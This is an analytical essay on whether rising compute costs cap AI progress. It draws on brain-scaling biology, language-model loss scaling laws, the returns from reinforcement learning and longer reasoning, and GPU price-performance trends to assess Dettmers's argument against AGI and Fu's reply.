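A brain with ten times the grey matter therefore has about 17 times the white matter. Zhang and Sejnowski explain the exponent through geometry. They assume that every square millimetre of cortex sends out the same total cross-section of long-distance axons, so white matter volume depends on the cortex's surface area and the average length of the fibres. If G is the volume of grey matter and T its thickness, the surface area is G/T. If the fibres are as short as possible, their average length grows with the brain's width, roughly as G^(1/3). Multiplying area by length gives G^(4/3)/T. Thickness grows as about G^0.10, so the exponent is 4/3 − 0.10 ≈ 1.23.

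Later studies confirm that white matter grows faster than grey matter, but they do not confirm that a single law covers all mammals. *Frontal White Matter Volume Is Associated with Brain Enlargement* found an exponent of 1.18 in 18 species of monkeys, apes and humans. *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species* (2019) compared several groups of mammals and found no universal relationship. *Efficient Physical Embedding of Topologically Complex Information Processing Networks* offers a different explanation, which derives the growth of white matter from the brain's version of Rent's rule and allows the exponent to vary between groups.

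When size means the number of neurons, scaling differs greatly between rodents and primates. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* measured how the volume of the cortex, including white matter, grows with its number of neurons. In rodents the exponent is 1.65, so ten times the neurons need 45 times the volume. In primates it is 0.97, so ten times the neurons need about nine times the volume. Neurons stay about the same size in larger primate brains, and primates connect a smaller share of them through the white matter than rodents do.

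Wiring in brains can grow much faster than the number of neurons or at about the same rate, depending on the brain's design. Extra white matter adds proportionally less to a brain's energy use than to its volume. *Making BREAD* notes that white matter uses less energy than grey matter because its insulated axons have few of the channels that let ions through.

### Delays in a larger brain

Signals travel slowly along axons. In an insulated axon, speed grows roughly in proportion to diameter, at about 6 metres per second for every micrometre. In an axon without insulation, speed grows only with the square root of diameter, so doubling the speed takes an axon four times as thick. The next table uses typical speeds, and distances of 10 millimetres for a mouse brain and 150 millimetres for a human brain.

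| Axon | Speed | Across a mouse brain | Across a human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 micrometres, no insulation | 0.5 m/s | 20 ms | 300 ms |
| 1 micrometre, insulated | 6 m/s | 1.7 ms | 25 ms |
| 10 micrometres, insulated | 60 m/s | 0.2 ms | 2.5 ms |

If axons kept the same thickness, delays would grow in proportion to the length of the brain, or the cube root of its volume. In primates, where brain volume is roughly proportional to the number of neurons, a brain with a hundred times as many neurons would have delays about 4.6 times as long.

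Thicker axons could prevent this, but they take up a lot of space. If a brain became ten times as long, wide and high, its insulated axons would be ten times as long. To keep every delay constant, they would also have to be ten times as thick, which would make each axon's volume 1,000 times as large. The brain's volume would also have grown 1,000-fold, leaving no room for additional axons. So a brain can't gain many neurons, keep connecting them over long distances at the same rate and keep all its delays constant.

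In 1994, James Ringo and colleagues conjectured that delays force large brains to specialize. They estimated that a typical signal takes 25 milliseconds or more to cross between the halves of a human brain, which is too slow for tasks that need many rapid exchanges. Each half would therefore do such tasks alone and become better at different ones. *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size?* reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons, arguing that brains probably sacrifice some computing power to limit their size and energy use.

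Wang and colleagues found that some axons do carry signals faster in larger brains. From shrews to whales, white matter shifts from thin, uninsulated axons to thicker, insulated ones, and the fastest axons cross the cortex in 1 to 5 milliseconds at every brain size. Scientific American's *Mathematics, Cities, and Brains* also describes regular relationships between the cortex's surface area and the average thickness and speed of axons in white matter. György Buzsáki and colleagues pointed out in 2013 that brain rhythms, the waves of activity that help neurons fire together, have nearly the same frequencies in small and large mammals. They suggested that a small share of very thick axons keeps distant regions synchronized.

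The share of thick axons has to stay small. If 1% of axons are ten times as thick as the rest, each has 100 times the cross-sectional area, so together they take up about as much space as the other 99%.

These findings narrow Ringo's conjecture without refuting it. The few fast axons can carry signals that depend on timing, but most long-distance signals still take longer to arrive as brains grow. But delay can't be the only cause of specialization, because animals with tiny brains, such as bees and fish, also use the two sides of their brains differently.

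In *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter* (2005), Quan Wen and Dmitri Chklovskii argue that delays also limit how large a densely connected local circuit can be. Thick long-distance axons running through such a circuit would push its neurons apart and slow it down, so it is better to route them through separate white matter.

### Does diet fix the number of neurons?

Dettmers uses biology to support his case that intelligence has physical limits. He writes that one can calculate a primate's number of neurons "within 99% accuracy" from its average calorie intake, and that pregnancy prevents human brains from getting any larger.

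Even a brain's own energy use predicts its number of neurons only roughly. Dividing each primate brain's measured glucose use by Herculano-Houzel's average per neuron gives 5.4 billion neurons for the macaque (15% too low), 11.3 billion for the baboon (4% too high) and 81 billion for humans (6% too low). Total calorie intake should be a worse guide, because most of the food goes to the rest of the body.

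In 2012, Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel estimated how many calories primates of different sizes can get from raw food in an hour, then subtracted the body's needs to find how many neurons the rest could support. In their model, an ape that can't feed for more than about eight hours a day has to trade body size against neurons, which would explain why gorillas have large bodies but much smaller brains than people. A human on the same diet would need to feed for more than nine hours a day. They concluded that cooking probably removed this limit for our ancestors by making food easier to eat and digest.

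Their model supports Dettmers's general point that calories can limit the number of neurons, but not his calculation, because the same calorie intake allows different numbers of neurons in bodies of different sizes.

Later work has weakened the case for the model too. Alianda Cornélio and colleagues used a similar model in 2016 and found that the number of neurons an animal can sustain depends much more on how efficiently it finds food than on its body size. They also found that the growth of ancestral brains didn't jump when people began to control fire. In a 2017 comparison of more than 140 primate species, Alexandra DeCasien and colleagues found that fruit-eaters have about 25% more brain tissue than leaf-eaters of the same body weight. Diet is clearly related to brain size, but far too loosely to predict neuron counts to within 1%.

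The energy supply can also evolve. In 2016, Herman Pontzer and colleagues reported that people use about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees after adjusting for body size. Humans have about 56 billion more neurons than orangutans, which have an estimated 30 billion. At 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons, the additional neurons use about 340 kilocalories a day. Humans fuel most or all of them by burning more energy overall, not only by eating better food or saving energy elsewhere in the body.

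### Does pregnancy cap the size of the human brain?

Dettmers's second claim is that a mother's gut couldn't absorb enough food to supply two larger brains. Some research supports an energy limit in pregnancy. In 2012, Holly Dunsworth and colleagues proposed that birth happens when the fetus is about to need more energy than the mother can provide. In 2019, Caitlin Thurber and colleagues estimated that people can absorb enough food to sustain energy use at about 2.5 times their resting rate, and that energy use in pregnancy reaches about 2.2 times that rate.

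A woman who uses 1,400 kilocalories a day at rest has a remaining margin of about 420. A newborn's brain weighs about 370 grams and would use about 120 kilocalories a day at the adult rate per gram. A brain 50% larger would need another 60 kilocalories a day, plus the energy to build the extra tissue. The margin is a rough estimate, but it is enough for a larger brain.

A limit on brain size at birth also wouldn't directly limit adult brain size, because a newborn's brain is only a little over a quarter of its adult size. Most of the growth happens after birth, when the child drinks milk or eats for itself. Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues found in 2014 that the brain's energy demand peaks at about age five, when it uses around two thirds of the body's resting energy and the rest of the body grows unusually slowly. A larger adult brain could evolve through earlier birth, longer growth or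 slower growth of the body, though each would have drawbacks.

Neanderthals' brains were on average at least as large as ours, and an elephant's is about three times as heavy. The known energy limits put pressure on human evolution, but they don't show that the human brain has reached a maximum size. Whether a larger brain would be more intelligent is a separate question.

### Limits of bodies and limits of networks

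Feeding time, digestion and pregnancy limit brains but not artificial neural networks. The largest data centre on Epoch AI's list can supply its computers with as much power as about 50 million brains, at 20 watts each. Machines can also run each part of a network much more often, whereas a brain with all its neurons firing at peak rates would need far more energy than its body could provide.

Distance delays signals in any physical network, but the delay per metre depends on the material. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so it could cover 5,000 kilometres in the 25 milliseconds that a signal takes to cross a human brain in a 1-micrometre axon. Data centres get far less than this full advantage because switches and software cause most of the delay in them.

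In both brains and artificial networks, the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of units. Each connection in a brain needs its own synapse and a piece of axon, which take up space even when idle. A computer can store connections as numbers in memory and use the same wires and multipliers for billions of them in turn. This makes it practical to connect every unit in one layer to every unit in the next, which requires more memory and data movement rather than more white matter.

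## How much capability a larger network buys

Rising compute costs would limit AI scaling only if better systems had to be larger, which is the second premise of the argument for a ceiling. Most of the evidence for this premise comes from measurements of how loss falls as networks and training runs grow, but loss is an imperfect measure of what a model can do.

### How fast the loss falls

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, 10% gives 2.3, and 100% gives zero. The model's overall loss is the average over a large amount of text.

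Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls as a power of the training compute:

loss ∝ 1 / compute^0.05

Doubling the compute cuts the loss by about 3%. Halving the loss takes 20 doublings, or about a million times the compute. If text is plentiful and only the network grows, the loss is proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.076, so halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters.

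The formula by Hoffmann and colleagues splits a model's loss into E, which no model can remove, and an avoidable part. If a developer divides compute well between parameters and text, the avoidable loss is roughly proportional to 1/compute^(1/6). The exponent is 0.155 with Hoffmann and colleagues' constants and 0.178 with those in *Chinchilla Scaling*, which puts E at 1.82. With an exponent of 1/6, halving the avoidable loss takes 2⁶ = 64 times the compute, with about 8 times the parameters and 8 times the text.

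The two results differ mainly because the first measures the distance to zero and the second measures the distance to E. The table uses the constants from *Chinchilla Scaling* and 20 tokens per parameter:

| Training compute | Avoidable loss | Total loss | Change in total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1.68 | 3.49 | |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 0.74 | 2.55 | −27% |
| 10²² FLOP | 0.32 | 2.14 | −16% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.14 | 1.96 | −8% |
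| 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.06 | 1.88 | −4% |

Each hundredfold increase in compute removes a little over half of the avoidable loss, so the total loss falls by less each time as it approaches 1.82. The formula by Kaplan and colleagues instead predicts a 21% drop in total loss every time, but they pointed out that the loss has to level off before it reaches zero.

According to the later formula, no increase in training compute could halve the total loss of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit applies only to predicting what someone will write next.

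The amount of avoidable loss left in the largest models is unclear. The standard error of E in *Chinchilla Scaling* is 0.03, about half the avoidable loss in the last row. Hoffmann and colleagues had earlier estimated E at 1.69. The values also depend on the text and on how developers split it into tokens.

### Compute and test scores

In 2020, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, asked how much compute it takes to make fewer errors on standard tests. They first derived a minimum from theory:

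1. The number of parameters has to grow with the number of training examples, n.
2. Training compute is proportional to parameters times examples, so it grows as n².
3. The error falls at best as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many examples.
4. Compute therefore grows at least as the fourth power of performance, and halving the error takes at least 16 times the compute.

They then collected 1,058 papers and compared each model's error with its compute. Few papers reported the number of operations, so for most tests they multiplied the number of processors by processor speed and training time. The next table compares their exponents with those for language models.

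| Measure of error | Exponent | Compute to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical minimum | 4 | 16 times |
| Avoidable loss of language models | about 6 | 64 times |
| Answering questions about a text | 7.7 | 200 times |
| Image recognition (ImageNet), by operations per pass | 9 | 500 times |
| Image recognition, by hardware and time | about 14 | 16,000 times |
| Total loss, from Kaplan's exponent | 20 | 1 million times |
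| Object detection, translation and finding names in text | about 50 | 10¹⁵ times |

The measured exponents are rough. The 95% confidence interval for the ImageNet exponent of 9 runs from 7 to 13.9, and compute explained only 43% of the differences in performance. The papers also used many different methods, so the trend isn't what a single method would achieve with more compute.

Thompson and colleagues extended these trends to lower error rates. Cutting the ImageNet error from 11.5% to 5% would take 100,000 times the compute and cost about $100 billion. In object detection, cutting the error from 46.7% to 30% would take a billion times the compute. They didn't expect anyone to spend this much, so they forecast that progress would stall unless researchers found much more efficient methods.

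Researchers found more efficient methods. In 2021, Google's CoAtNet-7 reached an ImageNet error of 9.1% with about 1.6 times the chip time of NoisyStudent, a 2019 network with an error of 11.6%. With an exponent of 14, that improvement would have required nearly 30 times NoisyStudent's chip time. The object detection forecast was much further off. In 2023, the detector Co-DETR reached an error of 34% with a main network of only 304 million parameters. The extended trend predicts that this would take very roughly 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, hundreds of times the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

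ImageNet error rates were still around 8 or 9% in 2023, above the 5% target. Compute may not be the main obstacle to reaching it. In 2021, Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated that about 6% of the labels in the ImageNet test set are wrong, so even a model that recognized every image correctly would be marked wrong on those images.

### The scaling paradox

In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay from the research institute Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord defines accuracy as 1 divided by the loss. With Kaplan's exponent, the compute required then grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Ord points out that computer scientists rarely encounter powers above 3 and would hardly call a problem with a power of 20 tractable. He adds that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times the compute of its predecessor, a huge increase for one noticeable improvement.

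Scaling has nevertheless worked very well. Ord attributes this to early training runs being cheap enough for companies to increase their spending thousands of times over. He also thinks the practical value of AI may grow much faster than its accuracy.

The power of 20 depends on measuring the loss from zero. Ord writes that the Chinchilla results make the scaling look worse, because the loss falls more slowly than a power law. That is true of the total loss, but the same results give a power of about 6 for the avoidable loss. Halving the avoidable loss therefore takes about 64 times the compute, which is still a large increase but far less than the millionfold increase implied by a power of 20.

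*Diminishing returns* can also mean two things: that each increase in scale helps less than the last, or that results are worse than the known power laws predict. *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* argues that the first has always been true, and that people who use the phrase really mean the second. Ord's argument doesn't depend on the power laws failing, because it is about how much compute improvement takes when they hold.

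*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the returns are poor but argues that progress is unlikely to stop soon. Even if spending stayed at a fixed share of the economy, it argues, better algorithms would multiply effective compute by about three each year and better hardware by another 1.4, for a tenfold increase every 1.6 years. With an exponent of 1/6, each tenfold increase cuts the avoidable loss by about a third.

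Ben West raised a different objection in Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026). OpenAI had published graphs showing its compute and revenue both tripling each year, which would mean that exponentially rising costs pay for themselves. Ord answered that it would be a strange coincidence for revenue to grow in direct proportion to compute, given how little extra compute improves the loss. He thinks it more likely that higher revenue let OpenAI buy more compute. The graphs are consistent with both explanations.

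### Why loss can mislead

Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens don't test a model's abilities. Suppose a model can predict one token in a hundred only by solving a hard problem, such as the last number in a calculation. If a better model raises the probability of those tokens from 10% to 90%, the loss on each one falls by 2.2, but the average loss falls by only 0.022, or about 1%.

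A model can also follow the expected trend and still disappoint. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4 for *pre-training*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* used eight Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to estimate the benefit of extra compute. It found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well on benchmarks as that trend predicts. But Transformer's article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

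### Small gains, longer tasks

Small improvements can matter a great deal when a task has many steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a model that gets each step right with probability p and fails the whole task after one mistake. The longest task it completes with probability s has this many steps:

steps = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 99% success |
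|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

Raising a model's per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length of the tasks it can complete, even though the gain looks trivial on a short test.

This alone doesn't make compute more productive, because halving the error per step only doubles the length of task a network can complete. If the error per step fell like the avoidable loss, doubling that length would take 64 times the compute. Task length would then grow by about 30% a year if compute grew fivefold a year.

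Measured progress has been much faster. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures the length of a software task by how long it takes a skilled person, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Sinha and colleagues cite METR's earlier result that this length doubled every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, or about 17-fold growth per year. Unless errors per step fall much faster than the loss, most of this growth must come from something other than more training compute.

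Sinha and colleagues also tested whether size itself helps. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

Nearly all the models, which had 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, got the first turn right almost every time. Even the best one, with 32 billion, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger networks stayed accurate for considerably more turns, and the benefit didn't seem to shrink with size, though each model family had at most four sizes. This is some of the better evidence for the second premise, because the larger networks were more reliable at a task the smaller ones already knew how to do.

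Errors also became more frequent as the task went on. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers into the earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later, even those with more than 200 billion parameters. Models trained to reason before answering didn't have this problem.

The differences were even larger when models had to add many numbers in one turn. Without writing out their reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 (about 670 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (about a trillion) couldn't reliably add more than six numbers. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, managed more than 100. GPT-5 managed 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 384 for Grok 4. V3 and R1 are the same size, so R1's gain must come from training and longer reasoning.

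Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that good results on such an artificial task don't guarantee good results on real ones. In real work, a model can often notice and fix a mistake, and the simple formula doesn't account for this. In the discussion thread, Ord mentions an analysis in which Gus Hamilton found that agents' failure rates fall as a task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of the task lengths at 99% success differ from METR's by a factor of 20.

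### Better training in place of larger networks

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result. Ord cites an older Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed falls about threefold a year. Thompson and colleagues found a slower rate in image recognition, where three years of better algorithms were worth a tenfold increase in compute. If a threefold saving came equally from using fewer parameters and less training text, a developer could reach the same loss a year later with a network 42% smaller.

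According to Ord, such improvements lower only the constant in front of the power law, not the exponent. That seems true of most of them. But in 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that transformers have a better exponent than LSTMs, previously the main design for language, and that the switch to transformers accounted for most of the efficiency gained between 2012 and 2023. A new design can therefore change how steeply the required compute rises, though this seems to be rare.

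Smaller models have repeatedly matched older large ones. A comment in the discussion *How to update if pre-training is dead* estimates that DeepSeek-R1-0528, with 37 billion active parameters, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train. That is about a seventh of the compute used for GPT-4 and 100 to 200 times less than for GPT-4.5, yet R1 is far better than GPT-4 at mathematics and programming. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* predicts that any new capability of the best models will become widely available in less than a year, through open models that run on a personal computer.

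R1 owes much of its ability to *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that such training can replace about nine tenths of pre-training compute. In its example, a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of older post-training performs about as well as one with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the newer post-training. The figures are rough and vary with the benchmark.

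Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as coding. This is direct evidence against the simple version of the second premise. But the comparison covers only the final training runs, and OpenAI probably used more compute in total to develop GPT-5, since its projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

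The saving may also be temporary. Reinforcement learning at first made up about 1% of training compute, so tripling it hardly changed the total. Once it uses as much compute as pre-training, tripling it doubles the total. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but companies rarely publish the figures needed to check the prediction.

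### The price of longer reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. If it writes 10,000 tokens to produce a 200-token answer, it takes about 50 times as many operations as a model of the same size that answers directly, and the user waits longer. Unlike training, which the developer pays for once, reasoning adds to the expense of every answer.

*How Well Does RL Scale?* cites estimates that increasing the compute per answer 1,000-fold improves a model about as much as increasing its training compute 100-fold. You can use this ratio to work out when a larger network is the better choice. Suppose a developer has a dense network that was trained with 10²⁵ FLOP according to the Chinchilla rule and writes 1,000 tokens per answer.

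| | Extra training compute | Parameters | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | none | 290 billion | 5.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP |
| 100 times the training | 9.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.9 trillion | 5.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP |
| 1,000 times the reasoning | none | 290 billion | 5.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |

The larger network saves about 5.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per answer, so after about 1.7 billion answers it has saved as much compute as its extra training used. People sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025. Long reasoning is therefore a good substitute for size on a few hard problems, but using it for every question to a popular chatbot would take more compute overall than training and running the larger network.

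Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, argues that most of the recent progress in reasoning came from using more compute per answer. If he is right, benchmark scores overstate progress at a given price. But Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, points out that models also use more compute because they now complete larger tasks. If a model uses ten times as many tokens on a task that would take a person ten times as long, it hasn't become less efficient.

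The price of the same ability also falls quickly. For this reason, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues that the burden may not last, though it agrees with much of Ord's analysis. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. At that rate, an answer that costs $1,000 today would cost about $1 in less than three years.

### Will the substitutes run out?

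Reinforcement learning may run into diminishing returns sooner than pre-training did. In pre-training, a model can learn from every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may learn only whether a 10,000-token attempt was right or wrong. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses results for OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning helps only as much as a 100-fold increase in compute per answer. If this ratio and his ratio between compute per answer and pre-training both held over the whole range, matching a 100-fold increase in pre-training would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. Epoch AI objects that the data are limited and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since those models.

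Giving agents more steps doesn't always help either. *UltraHorizon* (2025) let GLM-4.5 explore three simulated environments with limits of 25 to 150 steps. In one, the average score peaked at 7.30 with 125 steps and fell to 6.56 with 150. In another, it was highest with 25 steps, and in the third it stayed low throughout. These results come from a single 2025 model, and later ones may cope better with long tasks. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed two benchmarks of long tasks. Average scores kept rising with time, but the later gains came from fewer and fewer of the models. Models with similar early scores could improve by very different amounts.

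In February 2026, Ord predicted a noticeable slowdown from 2027. He estimated that developers could increase reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and perhaps tenfold again. He expects compute scaling to matter about half as much to progress as it has since 2020. But he accepts that a new method could take over when the current ones run out, as reinforcement learning did when pre-training slowed.

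## Whether the costs add up to a hard limit

High costs could hold AI back in three ways. A larger system could be physically impossible to build at any budget. It could be possible but cost more than anyone is able or willing to pay. Or people could build it, but later than they would if compute were cheaper. Physical impossibility is a hard limit, and so is a price that no one will ever pay, but a delay is not.

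### The same cost formula with different budgets

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training run cost about $490 million. If training compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, the network can't get any larger unless the developer spends more or chips improve.

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimates that the compute used in leading training runs grows about fourfold a year and says that the number of operations a dollar buys doubles every two years. Under the N² law, the number of parameters can then double every year. The next table starts in 2025 and assumes that a run's cost depends only on its compute and on chip prices.

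| | Compute in 2030 | Parameters in 2030 | Cost of the run in 2030 | Cost in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed spending, same chips | 1 times | 1 times | $0.49 billion | $0.49 billion |
| Fixed spending, better chips | 5.7 times | 2.4 times | $0.49 billion | $0.49 billion |
| Fourfold growth, better chips | 1,024 times | 32 times | $89 billion | $16 trillion |
| Fourfold growth, same chips | 1,024 times | 32 times | $500 billion | $510 trillion |

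A $16 trillion run would use roughly a seventh of the world's current annual output, so fourfold annual growth in compute has to end even if chips keep improving. The exponent k does not affect when that happens. If compute grew linearly with parameters, each year's run would cost just as much, but the network of 2030 would be 1,024 times as large instead of 32 times.

### Dettmers's case

In his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers argues that scaling has only a year or two left. He is a research scientist at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University.

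Dettmers starts from the premise that computation is physical. A useful system has to bring distant information together and then transform it locally. As transistors shrink, arithmetic circuits take up much less space but memory doesn't, so memory now takes up most of a chip's area. In a transformer, attention gathers the distant information and the feed-forward layers transform it locally, and he considers this design close to the physical optimum.

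The imbalance between arithmetic and memory is real, but measured delays don't grow with the square of distance, and brains' energy needs don't establish a maximum for intelligence. The argument for a hard limit also includes no calculation showing that transformers are near an optimum.

In an earlier forum comment, written when he was a PhD student, Dettmers claimed that silicon could never match the brain's density of computation, because such a structure would overheat and nobody could manufacture it. As evidence, he said that stacked memory had only a couple of extra layers and such a high failure rate that it was barely worth making. Stacks of 8 to 12 layers are now standard in AI chips. He may still be right about heat, but a data centre doesn't need the brain's density. It can spread its chips over a large building and pay for the space and cooling.

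The essay's second premise is that linear progress needs exponential resources. Dettmers argues that physical resources take up space and interfere with each other when concentrated in one place, and that new ideas in a mature field overlap with old ones, so each new idea adds less. His example is particle physics, where increasingly expensive experiments have mostly ruled theories out.

Suppose a test score rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, the score rises by 6 points a year. If growth in compute slows to 1.41-fold a year, the score rises by 1.5 points a year. So when steady gains need exponentially more compute, the rate of progress depends on how fast compute grows, but progress doesn't have to stop at any particular score. This premise concerns how much compute improves scores, so it could be true whether k is 1 or 2.

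The third premise is that GPUs have stopped improving. According to Dettmers, their performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and manufacturers have since added features that can each improve performance only once: 16-bit numbers, circuits for matrix multiplication, stacked memory, a unit that copies data in the background, then 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. He expects improvements to whole racks of GPUs to run out in 2026 or 2027.

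From these premises he concludes that linear progress now has exponential costs. GPUs used to improve exponentially, which offset the exponential growth in the resources needed, so developers paid roughly linear costs for linear progress. Because that is no longer true, he thinks there is "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling" left.

The essay's title goes further than this argument. Dettmers counts a system as artificial general intelligence (AGI) only if it can also do physical work, and he expects robots to have little impact because data from the physical world is too expensive to collect. That objection would apply even if large networks were cheap.

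He also accepts that scaling improves models, and he points to two small Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, that reached frontier performance without enormous resources. Their results are evidence against a ceiling on capability. If clever training can replace much of the compute, progress can continue after scaling ends. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* goes much further, with a 75% guess that one high-end gaming computer from January 2023 could run a human-level AGI after a few years of work on the algorithms. That guess covers running the system, not training it, and nobody has come close to testing it.

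### How much of the growth came from better chips

If compute grows fourfold a year and operations per dollar grow 1.41-fold, the remaining factor of 2.8 must come from elsewhere, mostly from higher spending. Better GPUs therefore never offset the growing need for compute. In a separate 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of training the most expensive models had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016, so developers' costs were growing exponentially long before the change that Dettmers describes.

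If chips stopped improving, scaling would slow but not end. With spending still rising 2.8-fold a year, compute would also grow 2.8-fold a year instead of fourfold, and parameter counts would grow 1.7-fold instead of doubling. If developers kept increasing compute fourfold a year anyway, a single training run would cost a trillion dollars by about 2030 or 2031, roughly two years sooner than with improving chips.

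One way to test whether GPUs peaked in 2018 is to compare later chips with Nvidia's V100, the leading data-centre GPU of that year. The V100 already had 16-bit arithmetic, circuits for matrix multiplication and stacked memory, so these features can't account for any later improvement. The speeds below are Nvidia's specified peaks (tests by Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran imply about 14% less for the B200), and the prices are approximate.

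| | V100 (2017) | H100 (2022) | B200 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 125 | 989 | 2,250 |
| Price | $10,000 | $30,000 | $35,000 |
| Speed per dollar (billion FLOP/s) | 12.5 | 33 | 64 |
| Operations per joule (trillion) | 0.42 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

Speed per dollar rose about 5.1-fold between the V100 and the B200, without counting the gains from 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. That contradicts the claim of a peak in 2018. But it doubled about every three years, which is slower than the two-year doubling that Epoch AI assumes. Prices also reflect Nvidia's profit margins, so speed per dollar isn't a clean measure of how the technology has improved.

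The step from the H100 to the B200 is better evidence for Dettmers. The B200 has two pieces of silicon, each about as large as the H100's single piece, and is about 2.3 times as fast, so arithmetic speed per square millimetre of silicon improved by only about 14%. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, uses a finer manufacturing process, and the company specifies 22 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth per GPU, compared with 8 for the B200. Dettmers had counted faster memory among the few improvements left.

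He is also right that the gains from lower precision are limited. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports a 1.9-fold speed-up over 8-bit numbers when training Llama 3.1 405B, and up to threefold when generating text. In one training comparison, a competing 4-bit format needed 36% more tokens to reach the same loss, so the choice of 4-bit format matters. Developers are already using up this gain. SemiAnalysis reports that DeepSeek's V4 has 4-bit weights in its experts and 8-bit weights in its attention layers. A 2-bit number can take only four values, so there isn't much room to halve precision again.

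### Fu's reply

Within a week of the essay, Dan Fu published a reply, *Yes, AGI Can Happen – A Computational Perspective*. Fu is an assistant professor at the University of California San Diego and vice president of kernels (programs that each perform a single operation on a GPU) at Together AI. The company rents out GPUs and runs models for customers, so it gains if customers expect more from computing power. Dettmers works with far less hardware, and his first project on coding agents at Ai2 had only 32 GPUs.

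In Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu argues that developers waste most of the capacity of the hardware they already have. Leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often use only about 20% of the chips' peak speed, and services that generate text often use less than 10%. Better software and 4-bit training could recover some of the unused capacity. He adds that current models were trained on old hardware, and that clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs had not yet produced a model.

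DeepSeek-V3 helps explain the 20% figure. Its pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 2.66 million GPU-hours, an average of 343 trillion FLOP/s per chip. That is 17% of the H800's 8-bit peak but 35% of its 16-bit peak. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits, which doubles the peak without speeding up memory or the links between chips. Part of the headroom Fu sees therefore comes from the imbalance between arithmetic and data movement that Dettmers describes, and better software can only partly remove that imbalance.

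If developers doubled utilization from 20% to 40% and also gained the full 1.9-fold speed-up from 4-bit training, they would get 3.8 times as much compute from the same chips, which is about one year of growth at the usual rate. Under the N² law, that would allow a network 1.9 times as large. Both gains lower the constant a in the cost formula, but neither can be repeated many times. Utilization, for example, can rise at most fivefold from 20%.

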